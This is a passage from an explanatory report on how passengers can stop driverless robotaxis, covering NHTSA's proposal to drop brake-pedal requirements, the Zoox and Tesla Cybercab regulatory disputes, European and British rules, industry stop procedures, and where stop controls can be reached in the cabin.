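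This is the only clause that accounts for passengers' own safety decisions. Passengers who see the light before the trip can refuse the ride, but a light that comes on at 40 mph is less useful unless they also have a way to stop the car, which the proposal does not require.

The clause also leaves out most current riders. Converted robotaxis have manual controls, so their warning light could remain visible only from the driver's seat, where nobody sits. Their passengers are in much the same position as people in a Zoox van and seem to need the information just as much.

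A light does not help a blind passenger in any car. Four months before the brake proposal, the American Foundation for the Blind asked in its *February 2026 Comments on NHTSA Safety Portfolio* (2026) for blind passengers to be given some of the information that drivers get by sight, such as whether a tyre is flat or what caused a sudden stop. NHTSA has invited comments on whether phone notifications or in-vehicle alerts would work better than a light. A spoken alert would meet part of the foundation's request, but deaf passengers would still need an alert they could see or feel.

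A car without manual controls would also no longer have to light the warning when its parking brake is on, because the ADS keeps track of that itself.

### The end of the friction rule

FMVSS No. 135 requires the parking brake to be of the "friction type", which holds the car by pressing one surface against another. Crowell & Moring trace this rule to an older standard and to the assumption that the parking brake might have to serve as an emergency brake. NHTSA now considers the friction requirement unnecessary and would remove it for all cars, including those with drivers.

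A maker could then use a mechanical lock in the drivetrain, the parts that carry power from the motor to the wheels. Such a lock can hold a parked car, but it cannot gently stop a moving one. Friction brakes turn the car's motion into heat over several seconds, whereas a lock either fails to engage while the parts are turning or stops them violently and may break. A car with only this kind of parking brake would have no independent second brake for a passenger to use, even if a lever or switch were within reach.

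How much passengers would lose depends on what carmakers do. Many modern cars use the main hydraulic brakes when someone holds the parking brake switch at speed, and carmakers could keep that function. But the friction rule has meant that every car has a second brake that could, at least in principle, slow it, and the proposal would let carmakers leave that brake out.

The parking brake would still have to pass the holding test, which requires it to keep the car stationary for five minutes, facing uphill and downhill, on a 20 percent slope (a rise of one metre for every five metres of horizontal distance). It would also have to stay engaged by mechanical means alone. This would prohibit a brake that releases if the power fails, but would allow the electric parking brakes in today's cars, because the motor only sets the brake and a mechanism then keeps it clamped.

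This protects someone climbing out of a car with a dead battery, since the car will not roll away if its parking brake is on. But a fire crew that wants to push the car aside first needs a way to release the brake without power.

### NHTSA's reasons, and the question it left open

The agency argued, much as Google had in 2015, that a pedal within a passenger's reach could itself be dangerous. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* quotes its warning of "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". In 2016 the agency had only noted Google's concern, but it now gives that concern as a reason for changing the law. The accounts of the proposal do not mention any figures on how often passengers misuse controls or how often a passenger's intervention would help.

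The argument supports letting makers remove the pedal, though the proposal would also let them keep it. The argument does not justify leaving passengers with no way to stop the car. NHTSA told Jalopnik that it expected passengers to have "a means to direct an ADS-operated vehicle to come to a stop", and that the method would probably vary by manufacturer.

An expectation in the explanation of a rule is not binding, so a maker could meet every requirement of the revised standard with a cabin that had no stop button. In a footnote, NHTSA said it was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to stop the car or "how the ADS should respond to such direction". It therefore did not say whether pressing a stop button should stop the car in its lane, send it looking for a parking space or start a phone call.

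For now, the agency intends to rely on its power over defects. It can investigate a vehicle it believes poses an unreasonable risk and require a recall, even if the vehicle meets every standard. That could deal with a stop button that did not work, but it is a poor way to decide what stop buttons should do, because the evidence for a recall usually comes from problems that have already occurred on the road. In the meantime, makers have no requirement to design to, so each can teach its riders a different method of stopping the car.

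On the same day, NHTSA withdrew plans for AV STEP, a voluntary programme under which companies would have reported on their driverless operations in return for possible exemptions from the standards. The agency concluded that few companies would take part. According to Crowell & Moring, the National Safety Council, a non-profit, had wanted the programme to be mandatory. Independent assessors were an essential part of the programme and might have examined how a car responds to its passengers before the public rode in it.

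There is a reasonable case for settling the brake hardware first, because stopping distance is easy to measure and engineers agree on what a good result is. Federal standards also have to be objective enough for different laboratories to get the same result. Engineers still disagree about how a car in moving traffic should respond to a passenger's request. AVSC, an industry consortium, recommends giving passengers some way to interrupt a trip but noted that there was no consensus on how much control they should have.

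But NHTSA could have set modest requirements without resolving that disagreement, such as a marked control that passengers can use from every seat and audible confirmation within a second or two that the car had received the request. A technician could test both with a stopwatch. NHTSA could then have deferred the choice between an immediate stop and a pull-over to the standards on how an ADS drives.

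### Who objected

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members run driver licensing, vehicle registration and related law enforcement in the United States and Canada, asked NHTSA to wait before letting makers remove the brake pedal. In its letter of 26 August, AAMVA (2026) pointed out that a passenger's stop control would be separate from the service and parking brakes and not classed as part of either, so the brake standard would not cover it. AAMVA first wanted "concrete requirements" for how the control and the on-board braking system would work together.

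It also wanted cars to keep manual brakes inside for passengers and rescuers, and wanted those brakes to take priority in an emergency. It agreed that remote commands should not be the only way to brake, and said anyone operating a car remotely should hold the right driving credentials.

AAMVA is right that a common standard should come early. Once makers have built thousands of cars around their own stop controls, a standard will be more expensive to introduce, and the companies will have good reason to resist it. AAMVA's case for keeping the brake pedal is weaker. A pedal helps only someone whose feet are near it, and a Zoox van has no obvious place for one. Rescuers moving a stuck car also have to steer it, and no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. A pedal alone would let a firefighter keep the car from moving, but a good external stop command could do the same without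 anyone getting in.

The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of transport unions that includes first responders' unions, went further and asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. It wants enforceable safety standards for driverless cars before companies put them on the road. The federation quoted a letter that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, sent to developers on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. According to the letter, some cars had failed to recognise flares, smoke and fire.

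Those incidents show that an ADS can miss things a person would notice, which is the main reason for giving passengers some way to intervene. The unions' letter is about the lack of a wider system of regulation and does not discuss passenger stop controls. NHTSA could therefore answer most of the letter by finishing its driving standards, but it would still have to answer AAMVA's question.

The industry welcomed the change. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, called it "another brick in the wall" of federal policy, according to Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles*. The Drive, a car magazine, suggested that the agency could have also written a stop procedure for passengers.

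The proposal could also have done more to address accessibility, since a sentence about "a means" to stop the car does not ensure that any particular passenger can use it. According to NHTSA's *Research on the Accessibility of Automated Vehicles Report*, a Senate committee directed the agency in 2019 to develop goals for considering disabled people's access to automated vehicles in future changes to the federal standards. The American Foundation for the Blind asked in its February comments for tactile controls, including a call button that blind riders can find quickly.

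NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to late August, after a law firm asked for more time. By early December it had not announced a final rule, and the foot-control requirement was still in force.

### Zoox asks for an exemption

Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks afterwards if it has doubts. A carmaker whose design cannot meet a standard may ask for an exemption, usually for a limited number of vehicles.

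In 2022, Zoox certified its van and maintained that it needed no exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation. The two sides disagreed for about two years until Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*.

The agency granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations in August 2025 and a temporary commercial one in July 2026. The commercial exemption covers parts of eight federal standards, applies to up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and allowed Zoox to start charging for rides. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* reports that Zoox also had to remove or cover every statement that its vans fully met the standards.

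The exemption process was slow, and the cap prevents Zoox from building vans in the numbers Tesla plans for the Cybercab. But the process benefits the public because NHTSA reviews the design before granting the exemption and can attach conditions. NHTSA could use a condition to set requirements for passenger stop controls before any general rule exists.

### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

Tesla took the route that Zoox had abandoned, certifying the Cybercab as meeting all applicable standards, and began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit dated the same day, numbered AQ26002, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Regulators investigate only certifications that they think may break the rules, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026).

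A week later, the agency sent Tesla 21 questions. It asked how Tesla had established that the car met each standard, whether by physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis, and how the car could operate without an exemption. It also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary driver controls and then removed them, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

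Tesla may have decided that a requirement written for drivers does not apply to a car without one. That argument has some merit for standards that mention "the driver", since NHTSA accepted in 2016 that an automated driving system could fill that role. It is much weaker for the service brake, because the standard requires the brake to be operated by foot, which software cannot do. Centrum.cz also describes this as the most vulnerable part of Tesla's claim.

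Certifying the car with temporary pedals and then removing them might violate US law, which limits when companies can disable safety equipment that a standard requires. Tesla's guide for emergency crews mentions Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals, and describes them as usually engineering or test vehicles, but this does not show that Tesla used them to certify the others.

Tesla answered by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version contains no information about how the car complies. The agency's chief counsel can accept the request or require Tesla to release a version. NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab failed any standard as of early November, and had announced no result by early December.

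The only fines reported so far would be for failing to reply fully and truthfully. Tesla would owe up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum.

NHTSA may finish its new rule before it finishes the audit. Axios suggests that Tesla is betting either that its reading of the law will be upheld or that the law will change before the dispute matters. That bet looks fairly good for cars built after the new rule takes effect, but less certain for those already on the road, because a maker certifies a car to the standards in force when it was built, and a new rule would not automatically erase an older violation. When NHTSA announced the audit, it said that the existing standards remain in force until it completes the changes.

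The audit concerns whether Tesla could lawfully certify a car without a brake pedal and other conventional controls, so a Cybercab passenger would learn little from either outcome about the STOP button above their head. A finding in Tesla's favour would not mean that NHTSA had judged the button adequate, and a finding against the company could lead to an exemption that left the cabin unchanged.

### Rules in Europe and Britain

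The European Union checks vehicles before they can be sold, a process called type approval, so Tesla's American certificate would not be enough there. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve the automated driving systems (ADS) of fully automated vehicles, also addresses the question NHTSA left open. Annex II requires the ADS to give the people inside a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle.

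This gives passengers more than American law does, because a car must give them a way to request a stop before it can be approved. But the ADS still decides how and where to stop. The passenger in the smoke-filled robotaxi would have been entitled to the icon on her screen, but the car would not have had to stop within 60 feet.

In Britain, a company can apply for a permit to run an automated passenger service under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The authority deciding on the application must consider whether the service would improve understanding of how to design such services for older and disabled passengers. The Act does not require a stop button or any other passenger control, but the authority could require one for a particular service as a condition of its permit.

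## What happens when a passenger asks the car to stop

In both Europe and America, the automated driving system (ADS) determines where the car stops when a passenger asks it to. Industry groups have recommended how the system should choose the place, and Waymo has patented a set of buttons for requesting a stop. Most robotaxis now on the road offer only a weaker option, a pull-over request that the car may take several blocks to carry out.

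### Registering the request

A passenger can ask the automated driving system (ADS) to stop by button, touchscreen or phone. Engineers can wire a button directly to the car's computer, while an icon works only if the touchscreen does. A phone must first connect to the car. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Nemec, Aula and colleagues, 2019), Waymo's European patent on stop buttons, describes two ways to do this: a short-range radio connection, and a company server that relays the passenger's message. The server route fails if the phone or the car has lost its mobile signal.

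When a Zoox rider taps Pull Over, support staff speak to the riders over the van's audio to confirm the request, and the van then pulls over at the earliest safe opportunity, according to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025). The conversation should catch mistaken taps, but it may also delay the stop for a rider who meant it, and someone who is deaf or choking on smoke may be unable to answer. Zoox does not tell riders what the van will do if nobody replies.

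The passenger needs to know at once that the request has registered. *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, recommends two ways to do this. The car could begin to slow immediately, or a voice could announce that it is about to stop. A deaf passenger can feel the car slow, and slowing makes any crash in the next few seconds less severe. But cars also slow for ordinary traffic, so it would be sensible to do both.

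Without that feedback, a frightened passenger is likely to press again. In one version of Waymo's patented design, a second press on the pull-over button within a few seconds cancels the request. The car's display would explain this, but a passenger who sees smoke in the car may not read it. A safer design would treat repeated presses as the same request and put the cancel command somewhere else.

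### Finding a place to stop

The 2019 recommendations cover paid rides in cars that only an automated driving system (ADS) can drive. They apply when a passenger believes there is an emergency, such as a fire in the cabin, a violent fellow passenger or a collapsing bridge. When the passenger presses the emergency stop, the ADS first looks for an "immediately-available" stopping place that keeps the risks low, preferably outside the traffic lanes. If it finds none, it brings the car to a controlled stop in its current path, which usually means in its lane. It monitors the road throughout, so it can still avoid a pedestrian or allow for a lorry close behind.

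Where the car stops depends on the meaning of "immediately", which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium did not define in seconds or feet. An empty space just ahead would clearly qualify, but the gap a quarter of a mile from the hypothetical smoke-filled robotaxi would not, so under this procedure the car would have stopped in the middle of the street.

Waymo's patent supplies some numbers. Its inventors first filed in 2014, when the project still belonged to Google, and they describe a car with no steering wheel or pedals. One button starts the trip, another asks the car to pull over and a third makes an emergency stop. In Nemec and colleagues' example, pressing the pull-over button works as follows:

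1. A countdown of about three seconds gives the passenger a chance to cancel.
2. The computer looks for an open space among the places the car will reach in roughly the next ten seconds, moving towards the right-hand lane if necessary.
3. If it finds no space, it turns on the hazard lights and stops in the lane, as near the edge as it can.
4. If stopping there would be unsafe, for instance on a railway crossing or in a junction, it keeps looking.

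When a passenger presses the emergency button, the car stops without first searching for a place to pull over. It stops within about three seconds, or takes longer if its speed or a vehicle close behind requires it. A three-second stop is realistic on a city street, but at motorway speed it would take nearly all the grip that tyres have on a dry road.

The patent is inconsistent about busy roads. It lists them among the unsafe places to stop, then allows the car to stop in its lane "even if it is a busy road". Patents often describe several alternatives, so this may not be a mistake. Designers still need to settle this case more than any other, because city passengers will often want to stop on a busy road.

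The countdown and search add up to about 13 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 mph covers some 570 feet. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, found much longer delays when he rode in several Waymos in San Francisco in early 2025. His *Comparing Robotaxis* reports that after a passenger asked to end a ride early, the car could take several minutes and travel several city blocks before stopping.

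The patent did not oblige Waymo to build the car it describes. Waymo now tells riders about the pull-over command and the support line, and mentions no emergency stop. It may have good reasons, since its cars have angered cities by stopping in traffic, and a passenger who only wants a coffee should not block a lane. That justifies a long search for a place to stop after an ordinary pull-over request, but a separate emergency button could end the search when the passenger is in danger, as Waymo's inventors proposed.

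### Holding still and starting again

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggested that once the car has stopped, it could turn on its hazard lights and stay put until someone with authority, such as the fleet operator, allows it to move. If it may be there for a long time, whatever holds it in place should keep working even if the car loses power. A parking brake that stays clamped mechanically would meet this recommendation. The consortium also suggested warning passengers, by text or voice, that other vehicles may be passing close by.

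According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), the company's converted Model Ys flash their hazard lights at the normal rate while picking up and dropping off riders, but about twice as fast when the automation has switched off. A firefighter who has read the plan can tell the difference, but most drivers coming up behind will know only that something ahead has stopped.

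Staff then contact the passenger. A Tesla Model Y that detects a collision should stop in its lane and open a voice line, and staff will call 911 if nobody in the car responds, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*. After an ordinary pull-over, a representative contacts the rider through the touchscreen. When Smith called support from a Waymo and from an Apollo Go robotaxi, run by the Chinese company Baidu, he waited several seconds for an answer, though it felt much longer at the time. Waymo's agent could tell the car to pull over but could not open its windows.

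The voice line is least dependable when many passengers need it at once. Newsday reported that in spring 2026 a malfunction stopped more than 100 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan, China, some of them in fast-moving traffic. One passenger pressed the SOS button and heard that staff were coming. Another, a man surnamed Lu, spent nearly two hours on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. He could not get through on the SOS system, and calls to the number on the rear screen cut off automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a third needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. These cars had already stopped, but if the same fault had left them moving, a control that only placed a call would have been almost useless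 to most of the people inside.

After an emergency stop, the company usually decides when the car can drive again. In Waymo's patent, the stop disables the button that starts a trip, and the passenger cannot begin another without help from staff, if at all. Once a Model Y's automation has switched off, Tesla does not let the car drive itself again until a representative has reviewed the incident. These restrictions protect a passenger who is still getting out and anyone trying to help, but a car stopped by mistake in a live lane has to wait there for an employee.

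It is less clear whether a passenger should be able to cancel an emergency stop, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left the question for further research. After an accidental press, cancelling would get the car out of danger sooner. But one of the consortium's examples of an emergency is an attack by another passenger, and an attacker could cancel the stop as easily as the victim could request it. One compromise would be to let passengers cancel a pull-over, as Waymo does, but let only staff who have looked through the cabin camera cancel an emergency stop.

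### The comparison with a lift

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) published its own best practice in June 2020. Its director, Edward Straub, defined two emergency features in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). A passenger-initiated emergency stop commands the vehicle to come to a controlled stop, and the fleet's staff may then restart it. A passenger-initiated emergency call connects the passenger to those staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

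AVSC recommended that every driverless car in a managed fleet have an emergency stop, a call button or both, so a car with only a call button would comply. This was less strict than what the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium had recommended a year earlier, which was an emergency stop in every driverless fleet car carrying paying passengers.

Straub compared the two features with the stop and call buttons in a lift. People in a lift know that they do not control it but can stop it or ask for help, he told ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. The comparison explains the passenger's role well, because nobody expects a person in a lift to supervise the motor or thinks that pressing the stop button makes that person the operator.

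A lift's stop switch is an imperfect guide to what a robotaxi's stop button does. A lift that stops between floors is in its own shaft, where nothing will run into it, while a car that stops in its lane may have a lorry behind it. A lift also has only one path, so it needs no procedure for choosing where to stop. The traditional lift switch cuts power to the motor and to the device that holds the brake open, so springs clamp the brake whatever the lift's controller is doing. A robotaxi's button normally sends a stop request to the car's controller, so a passenger who trusts it because it looks like a lift button may expect too much.

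### What the companies offer

Motional, a developer of driverless Hyundai taxis, planned one of the better-equipped cabins. Its *Designing a Familiar and Intuitive Driverless Robotaxi Experience* (2021) describes a physical pull-over button, with a raised shape, beneath each of three screens. Two buttons on the ceiling place a priority call to staff. The company's *DriverlessEd Chapter 6* (2023) adds that a passenger who unexpectedly needs to end the ride can do so through those staff.

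MOIA, a ride-sharing company owned by Volkswagen, has a red button labelled SOS/Stop above the seat in its vehicles. MOIA tells riders that the button connects them to the control centre and that a safety driver, who is still on board during the test rides, will also help. It does not tell them whether pressing the button also stops the vehicle, although the label suggests that it does.

Apollo Go's controls seem to differ between cities. The Dubai Taxi Company says an emergency button in its Apollo Go cars gives access to the police. In Wuhan, Smith could change his destination in the app but found no command to stop early, and the support icon offered a choice between SOS and general help. He did not ask an agent to stop the car. An Apollo Go agent might be able to do more than a Waymo agent, because Baidu's remote drivers can steer and brake its cars themselves.

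The table gives the date of each company's document, or of a saved copy where the page itself has no date.

| Service and date | Controls for stopping or calling | Emergency stop or pull-over only | Where riders can use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 31 May 2026 | On-screen icon; phone app | Pull-over only | In-car screen; phone from any seat |
| Zoox, September 2025 | On-screen icon; physical call button overhead | Pull-over only, with staff confirming; overhead button calls staff | A screen at every seat; a call button above each row |
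| Tesla Cybercab, 4 September 2026 | On-screen icon; phone app; physical STOP button; door lever pulled fully | Pull-over from the icon, app or STOP button; emergency stop from the lever, though perhaps a pull-over at high speed | Shared screen and ceiling button between the two seats; a lever on each door |
| Tesla Model Y, 3 June 2026 | On-screen icon; phone app | Pull-over only | Touchscreen; phone from any seat |
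| Motional, October 2021 (planned design) | Physical button below each screen; two physical call buttons on the ceiling | Pull-over only; ceiling buttons call staff | Three sets of buttons for four riders |
| MOIA, 22 June 2026 (test rides) | Physical SOS/Stop button | Calls the control centre; effect on the vehicle not stated | Above the seat |
| Apollo Go in Dubai, 30 May 2026 (Dubai Taxi Company) | Emergency button, type not stated | Neither; calls the police | Inside the car, seat not stated |
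| Apollo Go in Wuhan, early 2025 (Smith) | On-screen SOS and support | Neither found; both contact staff | In-car screen |

Some of these entries may be out of date. Zoox has since revised its interior and touchscreen, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, and Motional's plans are five years old.

The Cybercab is the only car in the table whose riders have instructions for making an emergency stop. They pull the door lever. Tesla reserves this for imminent danger, or for a ride that does not stop after a pull-over request. A light pull does nothing during a ride, and the car stops in its lane only after a full pull opens the door. Even a passenger who wants to stay inside therefore has to unlatch the door while the car is moving.

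Tesla also gives conflicting advice about the STOP button on the ceiling. On one page of its rider guide, it reserves the button for emergencies, but on another it suggests using the button to end a ride when there is no immediate danger, which fits what the button does.

During early rides in Tesla's converted Model Ys, only an employee could order an immediate stop. A safety monitor in the front passenger seat had an on-screen button marked Stop in Lane, while riders had Pull Over and Support, according to Not a Tesla App. Teslarati describes a monitor pressing Stop in Lane when a delivery lorry began parking in front of a car that seemed unable to respond properly. Tesla evidently believed that someone in the cabin might need to stop the car at once, and it could reasonably trust a trained employee watching the road more than a passenger watching a film. But when the monitor leaves, the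 passenger is the only person who can see what is happening inside, and Tesla's help page gives that passenger only the slower command, Pull Over.

Undoing a seat belt is an even less reliable way to stop the car. Tesla designed the Model Y and Cybercab to park if a passenger's belt comes undone. When Smith briefly undid his in a Waymo and an Apollo Go car, both kept driving while a voice told him to buckle up. Zoox staff receive an alert if a passenger unbuckles and may end the ride. A passenger who expects a Waymo to stop as a Tesla does could end up unbelted in a moving car.

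### A Cybercab that kept looking

In a November 2026 *Sunday Times* column, recounted by Potter in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described two Cybercab bookings in Texas. The first car waited round the corner from the pickup point while its voice assistant said it was moving. The second drove normally for a while, then ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that Clarkson could not see. He was worried for about ten minutes. When the car reached his destination, it drove on past several places where he thought it could have stopped, telling him that it was searching for a safe place to pull over.

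This is one passenger's account, written for an entertaining column, and Potter includes no record from the car to check it against. Some of the places Clarkson thought suitable may have been driveways or bus stops, where the ADS was right not to park. But a similar complaint had come from Dallas in April. According to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*, as traffic sped past on a highway, a Tesla robotaxi displayed a message that it was finding a safe place to pull over. A support agent came on the line, but the connection broke seconds later.

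Clarkson's ride shows the limits of a pull-over request. By the end, the car was already searching for a place to pull over, which is what the STOP button is for. Pressing the button might have made the car accept a less convenient space, and would have connected him to someone who might have been able to help. But if the ADS still applied the same standard to every space, pressing it would not have ended the search. The door lever was the only control for requesting something different. Potter does not mention Clarkson trying either one.

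The red lights gave him a better reason to want an emergency stop than the missed parking spaces did, but a car that has already entered a junction on red usually needs to get out of it. If he had pulled the lever when he noticed the light, the car might have stopped in front of the crossing traffic. Waymo's patent treats junctions as unsafe places to stop, at least for a pull-over. An emergency stop needs a similar exception, limited to the second or two it takes to clear the junction.

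Under the 2019 procedure, if a passenger had made an emergency request at Clarkson's destination, the car would have either taken an immediately available place or stopped in its lane. Other drivers might have had to wait behind it, but the passenger would have known that the search for a place to stop would end. A fixed time limit like the one in Waymo's patent would achieve much the same for an ordinary pull-over, and it could be longer than ten seconds when nobody is in danger.

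### When the ADS is at fault

In most of these designs, the passenger's request goes to the same automated driving system (ADS) that may be causing the trouble. This matters little in a cabin fire, when the ADS can still drive but has not detected the smoke, and more when the passenger wants to stop because the car is driving badly.

Whether the car can stop on request depends on the kind of fault. An ADS that has misread a junction or chosen a foolish route can usually still brake when told to. InsideEVs describes a Tesla robotaxi that kept circling a car park with a safety monitor in the front. The rider called support after the sixth loop, and a lap later a second agent stopped the car. If the computer had frozen or stopped accepting messages, the agent might have been unable to stop the car, and a button connected to the same computer might also have failed.

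On factory machinery, the emergency stop must override everything else the machine is doing. This is a requirement of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, which allows two kinds of stop. In category 0, the moving parts lose power immediately. In category 1, they keep power until they have braked under control, then lose it. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. A passenger's stop request would satisfy neither category if the car's controller could postpone it while looking for a better place to stop.

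Driverless cars have controls that shut the automation off. Motional (2021) wrote that its driverless vehicles, like those of most developers, had a "red button", a switch or other control for ending operation in an emergency. In Zoox's test vehicles, which are converted Toyota Highlanders, a red button in the middle of the dashboard turns off the automated mode, so that the vehicle drives like an ordinary car. Zoox (2025) tells emergency crews to make sure the vehicle is in Park before pressing the button, since a passenger who pressed it at 40 mph with nobody behind the wheel would leave the car without a driver.

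A car coasts when its motor loses power, so something must also apply the brakes and keep steering. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car travelling at 65 mph whose front wheels suddenly pointed straight ahead would drift nearly three feet sideways in the first second, about the distance between the side of a car and the edge of its lane. An independent stop would also need its own sensors to take account of a motorcycle alongside or a lorry behind, and would then begin to resemble a second ADS.

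A stop that depends on the ADS can keep the car in its lane and allow for the traffic, but it may come late or never. At 65 mph, the car travels another 95 feet for each second of delay. Neither design is clearly safer at every speed. A crude stop that works independently of the ADS is unlikely to do much harm in slow city traffic, where the car can stop in a short distance and following drivers have time to react, but it is much more dangerous on a motorway.

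The better design is probably closer to category 1. The button would signal both the ADS and a small, separate controller that could brake and steer the car along the last safe path. The ADS would have perhaps a second to start slowing the car. If it did not, the separate controller would brake to a standstill and keep the motor off until staff had checked the car. Passengers would get the ADS's more careful stop unless it was not working, in which case the stop would be rougher.

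Such a controller could malfunction and brake when nobody had asked. If that happened once in a million rides, it would happen about once every 20 days in California alone, where Waymo provides 51,000 rides a day. Most of those stops would injure nobody, but one on a motorway could cause a serious crash. Whether the controller made the fleet safer would depend on how often the ADS failed to respond to passengers who had good reason to stop. Operators could estimate this by counting unanswered requests in their records.

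Clarkson needed a limit on the car's search for a safe place to stop, and an independent brake would not necessarily have helped him. His car seems to have been responding normally to its instruction to look for a safe place, so a separate controller that checked only whether the ADS was working would have detected no fault.

### Asking for less than a full stop

A passenger who is uneasy but unsure has few choices between doing nothing and ending the ride. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla do not tell riders of any command to slow the car or leave more room in front. Passengers regularly ask human taxi drivers to do these things, and that often resolves the concern. Slowing from 40 mph to 20 mph removes three-quarters of the car's kinetic energy and gives the passenger and the ADS more time to assess the situation.

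Graded intervention means offering some of these intermediate steps. With the emergency call that WardsAuto describes, staff can already reroute the car without stopping it. Waymo's patent describes two strengths of stop, with a chance to cancel the milder one. A "slow down" command would add a step that the ADS could carry out by itself, but it must not let the car crawl along a fast road, where driving at 20 mph is dangerous.

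Giving a mild command by mistake does less harm than stopping the car by mistake. If the smell of smoke turns out to come from a lorry in front, a passenger who has only slowed the car can let it speed up again, and no one has had to wait behind a stationary robotaxi. People may therefore act earlier, while they are still uncertain. But every extra command gives a frightened person another choice to make. According to ANSI, AVSC wanted the emergency features to be noticeably different from ordinary changes to the trip. A row of five similar icons would defeat that purpose.

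The car could instead take the passenger through the steps automatically. A single press on an emergency button would start it slowing, which would confirm that the press had worked. The ADS would have ten seconds to find a space before it had to stop in the lane, and a separate control would let the passenger demand an immediate stop at any point. The hypothetical robotaxi might slow gently from 30 mph to 15 mph while it searched. It would stop within about 300 feet of the woman's tap, rather than the quarter of a mile it travelled to reach a gap in the parked cars.

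## Where a control must be for everyone to reach it

A stop control is no use to passengers who cannot reach it. US safety rules require certain hand controls to be within reach of a belted driver, but they have no similar requirement for passengers. Regulators' detailed rules on reachable buttons on buses and in buildings are a good guide to where a robotaxi's stop control should go, although none of them requires a robotaxi to have it there.

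### The reach envelope

A seated person's reach envelope is roughly part of a sphere, with the shoulder at its centre and the arm as its radius. Shorter passengers usually have lower shoulders and shorter arms, both of which make a control near the ceiling harder to reach. Each arm has its own envelope, so someone sitting by the right-hand door can easily touch the door with their right hand but has to use their left for anything in the middle of the car.

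A reclined seat and a fastened belt both reduce how far a passenger can reach. Reclining moves the shoulder back and down, further from anything in front or overhead. The lap belt holds the hips in place, so the passenger can reach further only by leaning or twisting. Most shoulder belts unwind as the wearer leans slowly forward, but lock when the car brakes hard or someone jerks the strap. The belt may therefore stop a frightened passenger who lunges for a button, even if it would let them lean towards it slowly.

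Passengers also have to be able to work the control, not just touch it. People push less firmly and aim less accurately with a fully stretched arm than with a bent one, and the hand moves with every bump in the road. A touchscreen needs almost no force, but the finger has to land on a small icon. A large button is easier to hit, but a stiff one may be too hard to push at arm's length. Both kinds work best when they are well within reach.

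### Controls placed for the driver

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 101; Controls and displays* (FMVSS No. 101) requires makers to put certain hand controls, such as the horn and turn signals, where the driver can operate them with a seat belt on. The standard gives no maximum distance, has no equivalent requirement for passengers, and does not list a stop button for passengers among its controls.

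Even drivers have found this protection vague. A bus driver who disliked where the pedals were complained to NHTSA that no law said, exactly, "You have to put the brakes in the right place." NHTSA replied that the standard covered pedals, as it then did, but the current version defines a control as something worked by hand.

Federal rules define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", a definition quoted in NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019). Nobody in a Cybercab or a Zoox van fits this definition. A converted robotaxi has a driver's seat, so the standard ensures someone sitting there could reach the horn, but the seat is normally empty.

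Nearly all of these controls are out of reach from the back seat. If the rear passenger's hips are 36 inches behind the driver's, a switch 24 inches in front of the driver's hips is 60 inches in front of the passenger's. A passenger wearing a lap belt can't lean far enough to reach it. Companies that convert cars therefore have to add controls for the back seat.

### A small woman and a ten-year-old

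Suppose a small woman and a ten-year-old child take turns in the right rear seat of a converted robotaxi. The designers are considering putting a stop control on the ceiling, on a screen between the front seats, or on a panel beside the passenger.

The body sizes in this example are round figures chosen for illustration, not survey data. The woman's shoulder is 20 inches from her hips, measured along her back, and she can press a button up to 25 inches from her shoulder. For the child, these distances are 17 and 23 inches. The backrest leans 20 degrees from vertical, and neither passenger uses a booster seat. The calculation assumes a straight arm and leaves out the inch or two people can gain by stretching the shoulder.

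The distance from the shoulder to a control is √(*f*² + *s*² + *v*²), where *f*, *s* and *v* are the forward, sideways and vertical distances between them. When the woman sits back, her shoulder is 20 × sin 20°, or 6.8 inches, behind her hips and 20 × cos 20°, or 18.8 inches, above the seat. The screen is 28 inches in front of her hips, 12 inches above the seat and 8 inches to the side of her nearer shoulder. That makes *f* 34.8 inches, *s* 8 inches and *v* 6.8 inches, so the screen is about 36 inches from her shoulder, 11 inches beyond her reach.

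The table gives the results for all three controls, with forward distance measured from the hips, height from the seat and sideways distance from the nearer shoulder.

| Control | Woman sitting back (reach 25 in) | Child sitting back (reach 23 in) | After changing posture |
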